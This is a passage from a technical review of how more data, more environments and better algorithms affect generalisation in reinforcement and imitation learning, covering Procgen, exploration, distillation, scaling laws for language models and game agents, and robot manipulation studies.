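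Extra attempts do turn up some rare situations. If the player strays onto a certain ledge once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of recording it at least once is about 10% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000. But the ledge's expected share of the data stays the same. Behavioural cloning minimises the average error over recorded states, which for a large dataset is close to

$$\sum_s d^{\beta}(s)\,\ell(s)$$

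Here $d^{\beta}(s)$ is the share of time that the behaviour policy $\beta$ spends in state $s$, and $\ell(s)$ is the clone's error there. More attempts by the same player don't change the weights $d^{\beta}(s)$, but a different player or different starting points would, even in the same 200 levels. The constant gap is therefore evidence about the effect of repetition, but little evidence about the effect of covering more states.

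### From unfamiliar corners to unfamiliar levels

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a small example in which wider coverage helps in an unseen environment. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training environments has its own background colour and its own starting arm. The test environments have a white background, which never appears in training. Wider coverage helps in four steps:

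1. An agent that always takes the shortest route meets only eight combinations of colour and position. On the blue background it is always on the same arm, so the colour predicts the right move as well as the position does.
2. Exploration takes the agent onto the other arms. The blue background now appears with all four correct moves, and a rule that uses only colour fails.
3. Once the data include all 32 combinations, only position predicts the right move everywhere.
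4. A rule that uses position still works on a white background.

An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training environments but did not reliably solve new ones with white backgrounds. An agent that explored at the start of each attempt learned more slowly and reached a similar training return, but did much better on the white backgrounds. The extra data from exploring helped by breaking the link between background colour and action, even though it contained no white backgrounds.

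Coverage can also help more directly when a test starts somewhere the agent could have visited in training. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner, then tested them from another. The agents stored a separate value for each action in each square, without a neural network, so they could not generalise from one part of the grid to another. Some explored by making occasional random moves, while others favoured actions they had tried less often. Both kinds learned the best route from the training corner. Only the agents that favoured less-tried actions reliably found the best route from the new corner, because they had already learned about the squares along it.

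Weltevrede and colleagues call an environment reachable if some policy could have encountered its starting state during training. An agent that plays perfectly from every state it could reach in training will also play perfectly in any reachable test environment. The new corner of the grid is reachable, but a Procgen level with a new layout is not, so wider coverage can only help there indirectly, as it did in the cross.

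### Correlations that come from the player's habits

In the cross, colour predicted the right move only because the agent kept to the shortest route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (*Bad Habits*, 2023) call this policy confounding. An agent that follows certain trajectories can learn false correlations and form habits that fail when it leaves those trajectories.

Suppose the player in the recordings always collects a key before entering a corridor with a locked door. A clone trained on these recordings can learn to walk straight to the door without checking for the key. A clone that does this will get stuck at the door if it ever misses the key. Recordings of a player who enters the corridor without the key and turns back would give the clone counterexamples.

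*Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, distinguishes policy confounding from the causal confusion that affects imitation learning, because in policy confounding the agent's own behaviour helps create the correlation. An offline learner does not act during training, but it can learn correlations that the recorded player's behaviour created.

More data from the same environments can remove some false correlations, depending on their source. If a correlation exists only along the player's usual route, recording other routes through the same level can break it. But if every level shares the correlation, as in CoinRun, where the coin is at the right-hand wall, recording other routes through those levels won't break it.

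### Evidence from agents that explore

Jiang and colleagues also tested exploration on Procgen, using the standard protocol. Their agent keeps several estimates of the distribution of returns for each action. Disagreement between the estimates suggests a lack of data. If the estimates agree that returns vary widely, the cause is more likely to be chance or not knowing which level the agent is in, and trying the action again won't help. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest value of

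$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ measures the disagreement. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of $c$, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

The method's median test score was almost three times that of the earlier value-based method it builds on. Exploring according to total uncertainty, including the part that more data can't reduce, gave significantly worse test scores. These results are for test return, not the generalisation gap. Better exploration can also raise training return, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so the gap may have narrowed by less than test return rose.

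Weltevrede and colleagues studied what makes exploratory data useful. They used Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the doorways, goal and starting point vary. The agents trained on 200 environments and were tested on 200 others with new doorway layouts. Adding a small share of random transitions to one agent's memory barely changed its training performance and slightly improved its test performance, but made its value estimates less accurate. The value of an exploratory step depends on estimates for the actions that would follow, which the agent may never have tried.

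Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training attempt with a random number of purely exploratory steps. The agent then plays normally from wherever it has ended up and learns only from this normal play, which gives it competent play from varied starting points. The comparison with ordinary agents included the discarded steps in the step count, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data. They still did better on the new layouts, with both a value-based algorithm and PPO.

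More exploration alone did not achieve this. When Weltevrede and colleagues raised the exploration bonus fiftyfold, or gave parallel copies different bonuses as Jiang and colleagues had, the agents covered more of the possible states and actions. But they estimated values less accurately than the Explore-Go agent and did worse on new layouts. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of accuracy. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported improvements in some Procgen games but not in others.

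### Recording a skilled policy from more starting points

The same idea can be applied when recording data for offline learning, by starting a skilled player from unusual positions. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* using policy distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce a trained policy's outputs on a fixed set of states. They used the simulated two-jointed arm described earlier, whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. The arm always starts in the same pose relative to the target in the simpler task, while the harder task uses a different starting pose in each training environment.

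| Task | Data | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 2 shoulder positions | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Simpler | 4 shoulder positions | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Simpler | 8 shoulder positions | 1.16 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| Harder | 4 positions, one pose each | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Harder | The same 4 positions, plus each other's poses | 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Harder | The same 4 positions, plus random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

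In the harder task, new poses at the same four shoulder positions raised test return by about a quarter and closed about a fifth of the gap. Part of the narrowing came from a drop in training returns, although that drop was small compared with the variation between runs. In the simpler task, going from two shoulder positions to four closed half the gap. Because the tasks differ, these results allow only a rough comparison between adding environments and adding data from existing ones.

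The extra poses also brought extra trajectories, and the study did not include a control with the same number of repeated attempts. The theory behind the experiment does suggest that variety matters more than volume. For an average of $N$ distilled networks, it bounds the shortfall from the best possible test return by a multiple of

$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network and the data, and $\kappa$ measures how far a test rotation can be from the nearest training rotation. Two rotations that differ by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so $\kappa$ is 1.41 with two evenly spaced shoulder positions, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight. Repeating the same trajectories leaves it unchanged.

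In the harder task, the original recordings contain no rotated copies of one another, so $\kappa$ starts at its maximum of 2. Adding each environment's pose to the others completes the set of quarter turns and lowers $\kappa$ to 0.77 without adding a new shoulder position. The theorem covers only the simpler task and infinitely wide networks. Random poses do not complete the set, but they helped just as much in practice, so the benefit does not seem to require exact symmetry.

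Weltevrede and colleagues then returned to Four Rooms and compared three datasets. The first contained a trained teacher's ordinary attempts. The second was half these attempts and half those of an agent that ignored rewards and only explored. For the third, the exploring agent first moved to a new starting point, and the teacher took over from there.

Both more varied datasets improved distillation. An average of ten networks distilled from the teacher's play at new starting points did significantly better on unseen layouts than the teacher. Collecting the data took only about 12% more environment steps than the teacher's training.

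The mixed dataset worked much less well for behavioural cloning than for distillation. In distillation, the teacher can supply the right action for any state, including one that only the explorer visited. A clone has only the recorded actions, so it also copies the explorer, which earns no reward. The same problem may explain why Procgen clones did so badly when trained on a player's whole training history. An ensemble of clones trained on the teacher's play from new starting points beat a single clone trained on the teacher's ordinary attempts, but the two differed in both the data and the number of networks.

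### Coverage and performance in the training environments

Wider coverage can also raise training return. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this in 31 robot-control and simple game tasks. Their agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and then practise on its predictions. One agent collected its own data. Two others learned from that data without acting in the tasks themselves, and one of these received the same training batches in the same order.

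As in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment, the offline agents generally did worse than the agent that collected the data. Small differences in training led them to states that the online agent had rarely visited, where the world model predicted poorly. In a simple maze, the online agent's final route passed through places with a median of 650 recorded visits. For the two offline agents, the medians were 54.5 and 37, and neither reached the goal. Offline agents did even worse when trained only on the second half of the recordings, which contained the most skilled play.

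Exploratory data reduced the problem, but purely exploratory data worked poorly on hard tasks because much of it had little to do with the goal. In four-legged running, one of these hard tasks, data from an agent rewarded for both exploration and progress worked better than data from one rewarded for progress alone.

Regularly adding the learner's own experience, amounting to 10% of the dataset, also helped and largely restored the online agent's performance. A more selective method let the agent collect 2,000 steps whenever its world model's error on new attempts exceeded 1.35 times its error on recorded ones. This achieved similar results with added experience averaging 5.67% of the dataset. Chen and colleagues tested these agents in the environments where they had trained, so the results show higher training returns, not better transfer to new environments.

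### Synthetic variety from a fixed set of levels

Software can also generate new training data from old recordings. This data can help by building in useful assumptions, for instance that a small shift of the image should not change the action. Any facts it contains about unseen levels must come from the recordings or the generator's design.

In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025) altered recorded images to add variety, then trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce more data. They tested the method with existing offline algorithms on Procgen and visual control tasks. In the abstract, they call the reduction in the generalisation gap significant but give no figure.

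In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion world model on one million transitions from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games, with equal shares of expert, mediocre and random play. The model predicted the next image from the last four images and actions, while a separate network predicted rewards and when episodes ended. The agent then trained entirely on simulated attempts generated by these models, each 5 to 22 steps long and starting from a recorded state. A curriculum repeated the starting points where returns had most exceeded the agent's predictions, a sign that it could still learn more there.

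The table gives average returns on unseen levels. The first column of scores shows the best of six ordinary offline methods for each game.

| Game | Best ordinary method | World model, random starts | World model with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
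| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The full method beat the best ordinary one by 17% to 47%. Practice from random starts did little better than the ordinary methods, so most of the improvement came from choosing which imagined situations to practise. The paper doesn't report training returns for these agents, so we can't tell how much of the gap the method closed.

The improved scores are still low compared with results from other studies, although differences in evaluation make the comparisons rough. In Heist, the improved score of 2.91 is slightly below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play on unseen levels. In Miner, the clone that Mediratta and colleagues trained on a million expert transitions from 200 levels scored 7.9 on unseen levels, well above the 5.61 here. Better recordings of the same levels may therefore have helped more in Miner than the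 world model and curriculum did.

### Better algorithms with the same recordings

Averaging several networks can narrow the gap without new data. In the simpler arm task with four shoulder positions, a single distilled network had a test return of 0.78, an average of ten networks reached 0.86, and an average of 100 reached 0.98. Training return stayed at 1.17, so the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.19. All the networks match the teacher on the training states, but their random starting weights lead to different errors elsewhere, and averaging cancels some of them. In the bound above, averaging shrinks only the term with $\sqrt{N}$ and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged.

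Weltevrede and colleagues obtained a larger improvement in their 2026 paper on pessimism. They trained implicit Q-learning on recordings from just one shoulder position and used the fact that rotating the whole scene should not change the action. The usual way to apply such knowledge is to add rotated copies of the recordings. Their best method instead adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{recorded}} + \lambda\,\lVert \pi(o) - \pi(o_{\text{rotated}})\rVert^2$$

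This consistency penalty is zero if the policy gives the same output for an observation $o$ and its rotated version, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The table shows returns for unseen shoulder positions, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Recorded play | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
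| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty removed about 96% of the shortfall from the best possible return with expert data, 94% with mixed data and 78% with suboptimal data. These figures would equal the share of the generalisation gap closed only if the agents played the training environments perfectly. Rotated copies did nearly as well as the penalty with expert data, but much worse with mixed and suboptimal data. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that consistency between rotated scenes matters more for generalisation than accurate values, and that the penalty enforces this consistency directly. They found a similar pattern with conservative Q-learning.

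A better algorithm can therefore narrow the gap a great deal using the same recordings, at least in this task. But the researchers supplied the missing information by specifying in advance that rotation does not matter. Few problems have a symmetry this simple and fully known. Weltevrede and colleagues leave open whether the penalty would work as well with cruder changes, such as random noise, or in more complex environments.

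## Comparison with scaling laws for language models and game-playing agents

Language models have improved predictably as their training data grew, but Procgen agents gained little from ten times as many transitions. These results are compatible because scaling laws, the formulas that describe the language models' improvement, assume that additional training data come from the same broad source as the test data. The extra Procgen transitions all came from the same 200 levels, and the agents were tested on new levels.

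### The usual law and the condition behind it

For a model of fixed size, the usual law relates the error $L$ to the amount of training data $D$:

$$L(D) = E + \frac{C}{D^{b}}$$

The scaling law for a language model can be written as $L = E + C/D^b$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers estimate $E$, $C$ and $b$ from a series of smaller training runs. If $b$ is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the second term and leaves $E$ unchanged. When model size varies too, the law gains a similar term that shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows.

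Kaplan and colleagues popularised scaling laws in 2020, when they found that the error of language models fell as a power law in model size, data and computation. They advised increasing model size faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar computing budget because they trained it on four times as much text. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* that the disagreement arose largely from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

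More recent work keeps the general form of the law but treats its constants as specific to a data source and a training method. It also focuses more on data shortages. The supply of human-written text is growing more slowly than training sets, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the classical laws assume every token is unique, so they don't cover this case.

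Scaling laws for language models also assume that additional tokens are fresh draws from the test distribution. When a collection of web pages doubles, it gains documents by new authors on new subjects. Increasing the number of tokens, $D$, therefore increases diversity too, and the fitted curve can't show whether size or diversity reduced the error.

With recorded behaviour, the two can grow separately. Suppose that the error on new levels had one term for the number of levels $m$ and another for the total number of attempts, with $n$ attempts per level:

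$$L_{\text{new}}(m,n) = E + \frac{C_1}{m^{b_1}} + \frac{C_2}{(mn)^{b_2}}$$

This formula is only an illustration, modelled on the variance formula for two-stage sampling. If every attempt takes place on a new level, $n$ stays at 1 and both terms shrink together, much as in the ordinary law. If $m$ stays at 200, the error levels off at $E + C_1/200^{b_1}$ however large $n$ becomes. An experimenter who varied only $n$ would see a smooth curve that flattens out, and could easily mistake that limit for $E$, the error that no amount of data can remove.

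### What repeated data are worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out a law for the extreme case in which the additional data are exact copies. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, and made up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In their law, an effective amount of data $D'$ takes the place of $D$:

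$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15. At that estimate, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table shows the formula's results for the same $R^{*}$.

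| Passes over the data | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 $U$ | no repeats |
| 2 | 1.97 $U$ | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 $U$ | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.48 $U$ | 0.63 |
| 100 | 15.98 $U$ | 0.15 |

As $R$ grows, the exponential term vanishes and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + R^{*})$, or 16 times $U$. According to this law, repeating the text, however often, can't do better than a single pass over 16 times as much fresh text. With $b = 0.3$, a 16-fold increase would remove a little over half of the error that depends on data.

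Repeating data a few times does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had an error 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. But the law underestimates the damage from heavy repetition. In the formula, effective data never falls as $R$ rises, so the formula can't describe a model that gets worse with further passes, as some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models did.

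In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this damage directly, instead of inferring it from a fitted law, by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after about four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter. With $R^{*} = 15$, the older law would put the half-value point at about 25 passes.

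About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher error than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong therefore count all the tokens processed as $D$ and add a penalty for repetition:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{C}{D^{b}} + G\left(\frac{RN}{U}\right)^{p}$$

Another pass lowers the third term and raises the fourth, so beyond some point further training makes the model worse. This version fitted their 175 runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data form. The penalty also grows with the number of parameters. In a separate set of runs on a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one.

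The error also depended on how the repeats were arranged. With the same numbers of unique and repeated tokens, it was higher when Chai and Xiong concentrated the repeats on fewer samples, or replayed one portion of the data several times before moving to the next. A formula that only counts tokens can't account for these differences.

### Why an old level is not quite a repeated text

A new transition from an old level is only partly like a repeated token. Unless the player and the level are both deterministic, another attempt can provide new information about the level, so new transitions can be more useful than repeated ones for learning to play it.

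The comparison is less favourable for learning to play other levels, because the hundredth attempt at a Procgen level has the same layout as the first. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their models on held-out text from the same collection as the training text, which is closer to testing an agent on new attempts at its old levels. For a test on new levels, the number of levels is in some ways a better counterpart to $U$ than the number of transitions. The factor of 16 does not imply that recordings of 200 levels can be as useful as recordings of 3,200, because the factor comes from text and describes a different kind of test.

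Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025) applied the repeated-data law to robots. The company trained a model of fixed size on recordings of a robot picking up objects and putting them down. It then measured how well the model predicted recorded actions as the number of repetitions grew. The law's predictions closely matched the measured errors in three conditions:

- training on the original images and testing on similar ones;
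- training on the original images and testing on versions with altered lighting and viewpoints;
- training and testing on altered images.

The model trained only on original images did poorly on the altered ones, although the scaling law fitted its progress well. Training on altered images reduced the error on altered test images and on data with new backgrounds, scenes and objects. A good fit shows that the effect of repetition is predictable under a given test, but not that repetition will reduce the error to a useful level in new conditions. These curves track prediction error, so they also don't establish how often the robot would succeed.

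### A threshold in the number of training tasks

More data from the same tasks can help or harm performance on new tasks, depending on how many tasks the data covers. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a problem simple enough to compare the trained model's answers with the best possible ones.

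Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model receives a series of inputs $x$, each with a target $y = w^\top x$ plus random noise, and predicts the target for the next input. It must infer $w$ from at most 16 examples, without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, the ability that lets a language model learn a task from examples in its prompt. The training data contained $M$ different values of $w$, with new inputs and noise for each series. $M$ corresponds to the number of environments, and the number of example series per task corresponds to the amount of recorded behaviour in each environment.

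A model could reach low error in training in either of two ways. It could assume that $w$ must be one of the $M$ lists it has met, and average them according to how well each explains the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w_i^\top x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it does badly on a new $w$ that is unlike any of them. The other way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any $w$:

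$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets seen so far. Ridge regression is the best method for new tasks, which Raventós and colleagues drew from a normal distribution. On the training tasks it is slightly worse than the first method, because it doesn't account for there being only $M$ possible answers.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved as if only those tasks existed, and was close to optimal on them but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then held the number of tasks fixed and increased the data from 128 million series to 256 million and 512 million. The extra data moved the model's predictions on new tasks further from ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 training tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. The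 threshold between these two effects was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the number of series per step.

Above the threshold, the model did not find the solution with the lowest error on its training tasks, and this allowed it to solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they did not identify it.

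Smaller models were trained for four times as long to check that the result was not due to too little training. Their threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it did not move with longer training. Below the threshold, a model typically approached ridge regression at first, then moved away from it as it specialised in its training tasks. The best stopping time grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks almost doubled it. The WebShop agents described earlier showed a similar pattern with longer training.

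The threshold also depended on the problem and the model:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 numbers per task | Rose from roughly 16,000 to 33,000 to 66,000 tasks |
| Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights | Fell, but the model's predictions became less accurate |
| More layers or a wider network, starting from a small model | Rose |
| A wider network, starting from the larger standard model | Little change |

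The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the roughly proportional rise in the first row is modest. The third row is a reason not to assume that a bigger network will make better use of a fixed set of tasks, since a model with more capacity can also memorise more of them.

If game-playing agents have a similar threshold, adding transitions could have opposite effects in collections with few levels and collections with many. Mediratta and colleagues could not have detected such a change because their size experiment used a single set of 200 levels. The threshold's numerical value doesn't carry over to games, because the regression tasks are independent lists of numbers, while the levels of a game share rules and goals. The regression model also receives examples of each new task before it has to answer, unlike a Procgen agent.

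Developers who teach a language model to follow instructions face the same choice between writing more kinds of instruction and writing more example answers for each kind. Raventós and colleagues note that such collections are expensive and cover only a few domains. Their result gives a reason to prefer new kinds of instruction while the collection is narrow, because more examples of the existing kinds could make the model more specialised to them. It doesn't establish how many kinds are enough. There is no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them, and two instructions with different wording may require the same skill.

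### Scaling laws for game-playing agents

Several studies have found power laws for agents, but these need not describe performance in new environments. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained agents to imitate expert players of Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack. Pearce and colleagues trained models on human play from Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four fighting game. Two further studies used online reinforcement learning. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, covered three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a handwritten-digit labelling task. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used StarPilot and Craftax, in which the player explores, fights and descends into dungeons.

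| Study and setting | Did environments grow with the data? | Where did the researchers measure performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues, NetHack | Yes, each game has a new dungeon | Held-out recordings and newly generated games |
| Tuyls and colleagues, Atari | No, each agent had one game | The same game |
| Pearce and colleagues, Bleeding Edge | No, there were seven maps | The same seven maps |
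| Hilton and colleagues, Procgen | The study did not vary this separately | Attempts made during training |
| Hilton and colleagues, digits | No, the set of images was fixed | The training images |
| Zheng and colleagues, StarPilot and Craftax | Probably, as software generates the levels | 1,024 reserved levels or worlds |

Among games, NetHack comes closest to the conditions under which scaling laws for language models were measured. Tuyls and colleagues started with about 3 billion recorded steps by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game, and had it play more games until they had 55 billion. Every additional game had a new dungeon. They measured prediction error on about 10,000 held-out recordings, and average return over at least 500 new games for each model. Error fell as a power law with more computation, provided that they increased model size and the amount of data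 together, and return rose smoothly as error fell.

Their best clone scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. In the same comparison, conservative Q-learning scored 56 and implicit Q-learning 201. Those results came from earlier, smaller-scale work, so they don't show how the methods would compare at equal size, but they are consistent with cloning's advantage in Procgen.

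AutoAscend itself averaged 17,274, and the fitted law for return levels off well below that. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that missing information may be one reason. AutoAscend tracks what happened earlier in the game, and the clone's predictions improved considerably as they gave it a longer history, up to 4,096 steps. They also improved when its input included the player's inventory, which previous studies had left out. New dungeons can't supply information that the clone never receives, so in this respect the clone resembles the robot that could not detect which phase its demonstrator was in.

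The NetHack study provides good evidence that cloning can keep improving in new environments as the number of environments grows. But it can't separate the effect of additional dungeons from the effect of additional steps. To do that, Tuyls and colleagues would have needed to record AutoAscend repeatedly in a fixed set of dungeons.

Their Atari results show that the same kind of law can hold without any new environments. For each of eight games, they recorded about a billion steps of a trained agent's play to train clones. Error and return again followed smooth curves, and in most of the games the clones reached the expert's return. The data did not need to become more varied because each clone was tested in the game it had learned from.

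Pearce and colleagues' law has a similar limit, even though they collected 8.6 years of play. They trained models to predict either the players' actions or what would appear on screen next. No model saw the same data point twice, so they could treat the training error as an estimate of the error on unseen recordings from the same seven maps. The players, characters and tactics varied a great deal, but the study did not test the models on an eighth map, which would have been a new environment.

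Hilton and colleagues' digit task separates the amount of data from its diversity even more clearly. At each step, the agent saw an image from a standard training set of 60,000 and earned a reward for naming the digit. Over about 33.5 million steps, it saw each image roughly 560 times. Its performance followed a power law in model size and number of steps, but accuracy was measured on those same images, so the power law would look the same whether the agent had learned to read digits or had memorised the set.

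Hilton and colleagues reported learning curves for Procgen over 200 million steps, but no separate score on unseen levels. A learning curve measures performance on unseen levels only if the game generates a new level for every attempt.

"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" rates each agent by the least computation needed to train a model to the same return, because returns themselves don't always improve smoothly. In StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but little more to score 15 or 20. Five points can therefore represent a much larger difference in skill in one part of the scale than in another, so a generalisation gap that stays constant in points may be growing or shrinking in skill.

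Zheng and colleagues compared agents using Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treated each of the 1,024 reserved levels or worlds as a match between two agents, won by the one with the higher return. In StarPilot, the rating rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in computation, a lead that would win an agent about 80% of its matches. The scaling law predicted ratings reasonably well at 100 times the computation used to fit it, with errors of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. Similar formulas for average return were much less accurate.

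With the largest budget, Zheng and colleagues' Craftax agent achieved 54.0% of the maximum score after training on 135 billion frames. The previous best was 20.6%, from an agent trained on 4 billion. Both agents collected their own data, probably in a continuing supply of new worlds, so these results don't show how well an agent would do with 135 billion frames from a fixed set of worlds. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that one scaling law can hold for every environment. At one stage in Craftax, a smaller model overtook a larger one as computation increased, apparently because the agents were giving up one skill for another.

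Agents trained on many games at once have also improved with scale. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that adding 200 billion tokens from other games to an agent's training raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding images, video and recordings of agents in other domains raised it to 72%. Data from other games evidently helped, but each addition increased both the volume and the variety of the data. Separating their effects would require a comparison with an agent trained instead on another 200 billion tokens from the games already in the training set.

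## Robots: new places and objects against more demonstrations

Several robotics laboratories have varied the number of demonstrations separately from the variety of places and objects in them. So far, "environment" has covered both the place where a robot works and the object it handles. These studies usually vary places and objects independently, because a robot that can handle a new mug may still fail in a new kitchen.

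### Up to 32 places and 32 objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, which is much easier to carry between places than a robot. For each task, they trained a diffusion policy, a form of behavioural cloning in which a network refines random numbers into a short sequence of actions. They ran more than 15,000 trials on a physical robot arm.

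In the Pour Water task, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips it into a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. In Mouse Arrangement, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a mouse pad, facing forward. A tester gave each step up to three points, and the researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. The tester tried the policies in random order from each starting position, without knowing which was which.

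For each task, Lin and colleagues recorded about 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then with one object in each of 32 places, and finally in each of 32 places that had its own object. They trained policies on random selections of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, places or object-place pairs, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations for each selection. They tested each policy in 40 trials with unseen objects, in unseen places, or both. The table shows scores for policies trained on all the demonstrations for their selection.

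| Task | What varied | Score with 1 | Score with 8 | Score with 32 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | Objects | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 | −0.70 |
| Pour Water | Places | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.96 | −0.84 |
| Pour Water | Both together | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.88 | −0.58 |
| Mouse Arrangement | Objects | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 | −0.70 |
| Mouse Arrangement | Places | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Mouse Arrangement | Both together | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.92 | −0.68 |

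The exponents come from refitting the study's published scores with its power law

$$1 - \text{score} = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the number of objects, places or pairs. An exponent of −0.70 means that doubling $X$ leaves about 62% of the shortfall from a perfect score. For Mouse Arrangement with both varying, the refit reproduces the study's forecast that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 place-object pairs, which nobody has tested.

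Differences between the exponents mean little, because each fit has only six points and depends heavily on the highest scores. If the policy trained in 32 places had scored 0.92 on Pour Water instead of 0.96, the exponent would have been −0.72 rather than −0.84.

### Where extra demonstrations stop helping

The published scores also allow a direct comparison between more demonstrations and more variety. In the next table, the first column of scores is for eight objects, places or pairs, with a quarter of the demonstrations for each (26 to 30). The other two columns each have four times as many in total.

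| Task and what varied | Starting score | Four times the demonstrations of the same 8 | 32 instead of 8, same number of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water, objects | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pour Water, places | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pour Water, both | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mouse Arrangement, objects | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mouse Arrangement, places | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Mouse Arrangement, both | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

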